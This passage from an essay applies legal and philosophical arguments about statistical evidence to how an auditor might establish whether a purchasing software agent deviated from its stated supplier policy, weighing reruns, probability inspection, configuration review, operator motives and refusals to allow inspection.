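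A public accusation can do harm even without a formal penalty. Smith thinks it would wrong Joe to tell his employer that he is a thief when the only evidence is the number of stolen televisions. Thomson gives a reason that also applies to software. Someone who says "I know" invites others to rely on the claim, and should have stronger grounds the more those people stand to lose if it is false. She imagines a man who tells a friend to throw away his lottery tickets because he "knows" they will lose. The man knows only the odds, and could have told his friend those instead. Similarly, an auditor who has only a log can publish the likelihood ratio and its assumptions, and let customers decide what to do, instead of declaring that the agent deviated.

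### What corroboration can add

Smith accepts that DNA can be decisive in a conviction when other evidence links the suspect to the crime. An auditor with an improbable log can likewise look for a different kind of evidence.

The auditor's easiest check is often to rerun the agent's software on the logged situations and draw new suppliers, which could take minutes, whereas the original orders took weeks. If the new draws also reach a ratio of 1,000, bad luck is a much less plausible explanation. But the agent could still have been unlucky twice, so this kind of rerun doesn't satisfy Smith.

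If the auditor can read the model's probabilities directly, chance can't explain a discrepancy between them and the claimed policy. If the software gives C a probability of 0.03 where the policy claims 0.01, the agent can have followed its policy only if there is another explanation, such as a later update or the wrong version of the software. The log should therefore record which version acted. A rerun that gives 0.01 doesn't completely clear the agent, since the operator may have changed the software after the complaint or overridden its choices by hand.

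Inspecting the configuration can reveal the cause of a deviation. Thomson would call an instruction to prefer C when prices are close forward-looking evidence, like the drivers' party, because it explains why the agent would deviate. Inspection can also distinguish a deliberate choice from a bug.

A motive is weaker evidence, but it can still matter a great deal. Suppose 60 percent of operators whose agents favour C have a rebate agreement with it, compared with 1 percent of honest operators. Finding an agreement then multiplies the odds of deviation by 60. If the log alone makes deviation 50 percent likely, the agreement raises this to about 98 percent. This holds only if the auditor hasn't already used the agreement to choose a higher base rate. As Enoch and colleagues acknowledge, motive resembles group evidence in that it exists before the operator decides whether to cheat. An operator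 with an innocent rebate agreement would look equally suspicious, so the agreement should support the evidence from the log, not replace it.

The operator may refuse to allow a rerun or an inspection. Kaye's doubts about the gatecrasher figures suggest that missing evidence can count against the party who could have supplied it. But an honest operator may refuse in order to protect trade secrets, so a refusal is weak evidence unless the operator has also rejected a confidential inspection by an independent auditor.
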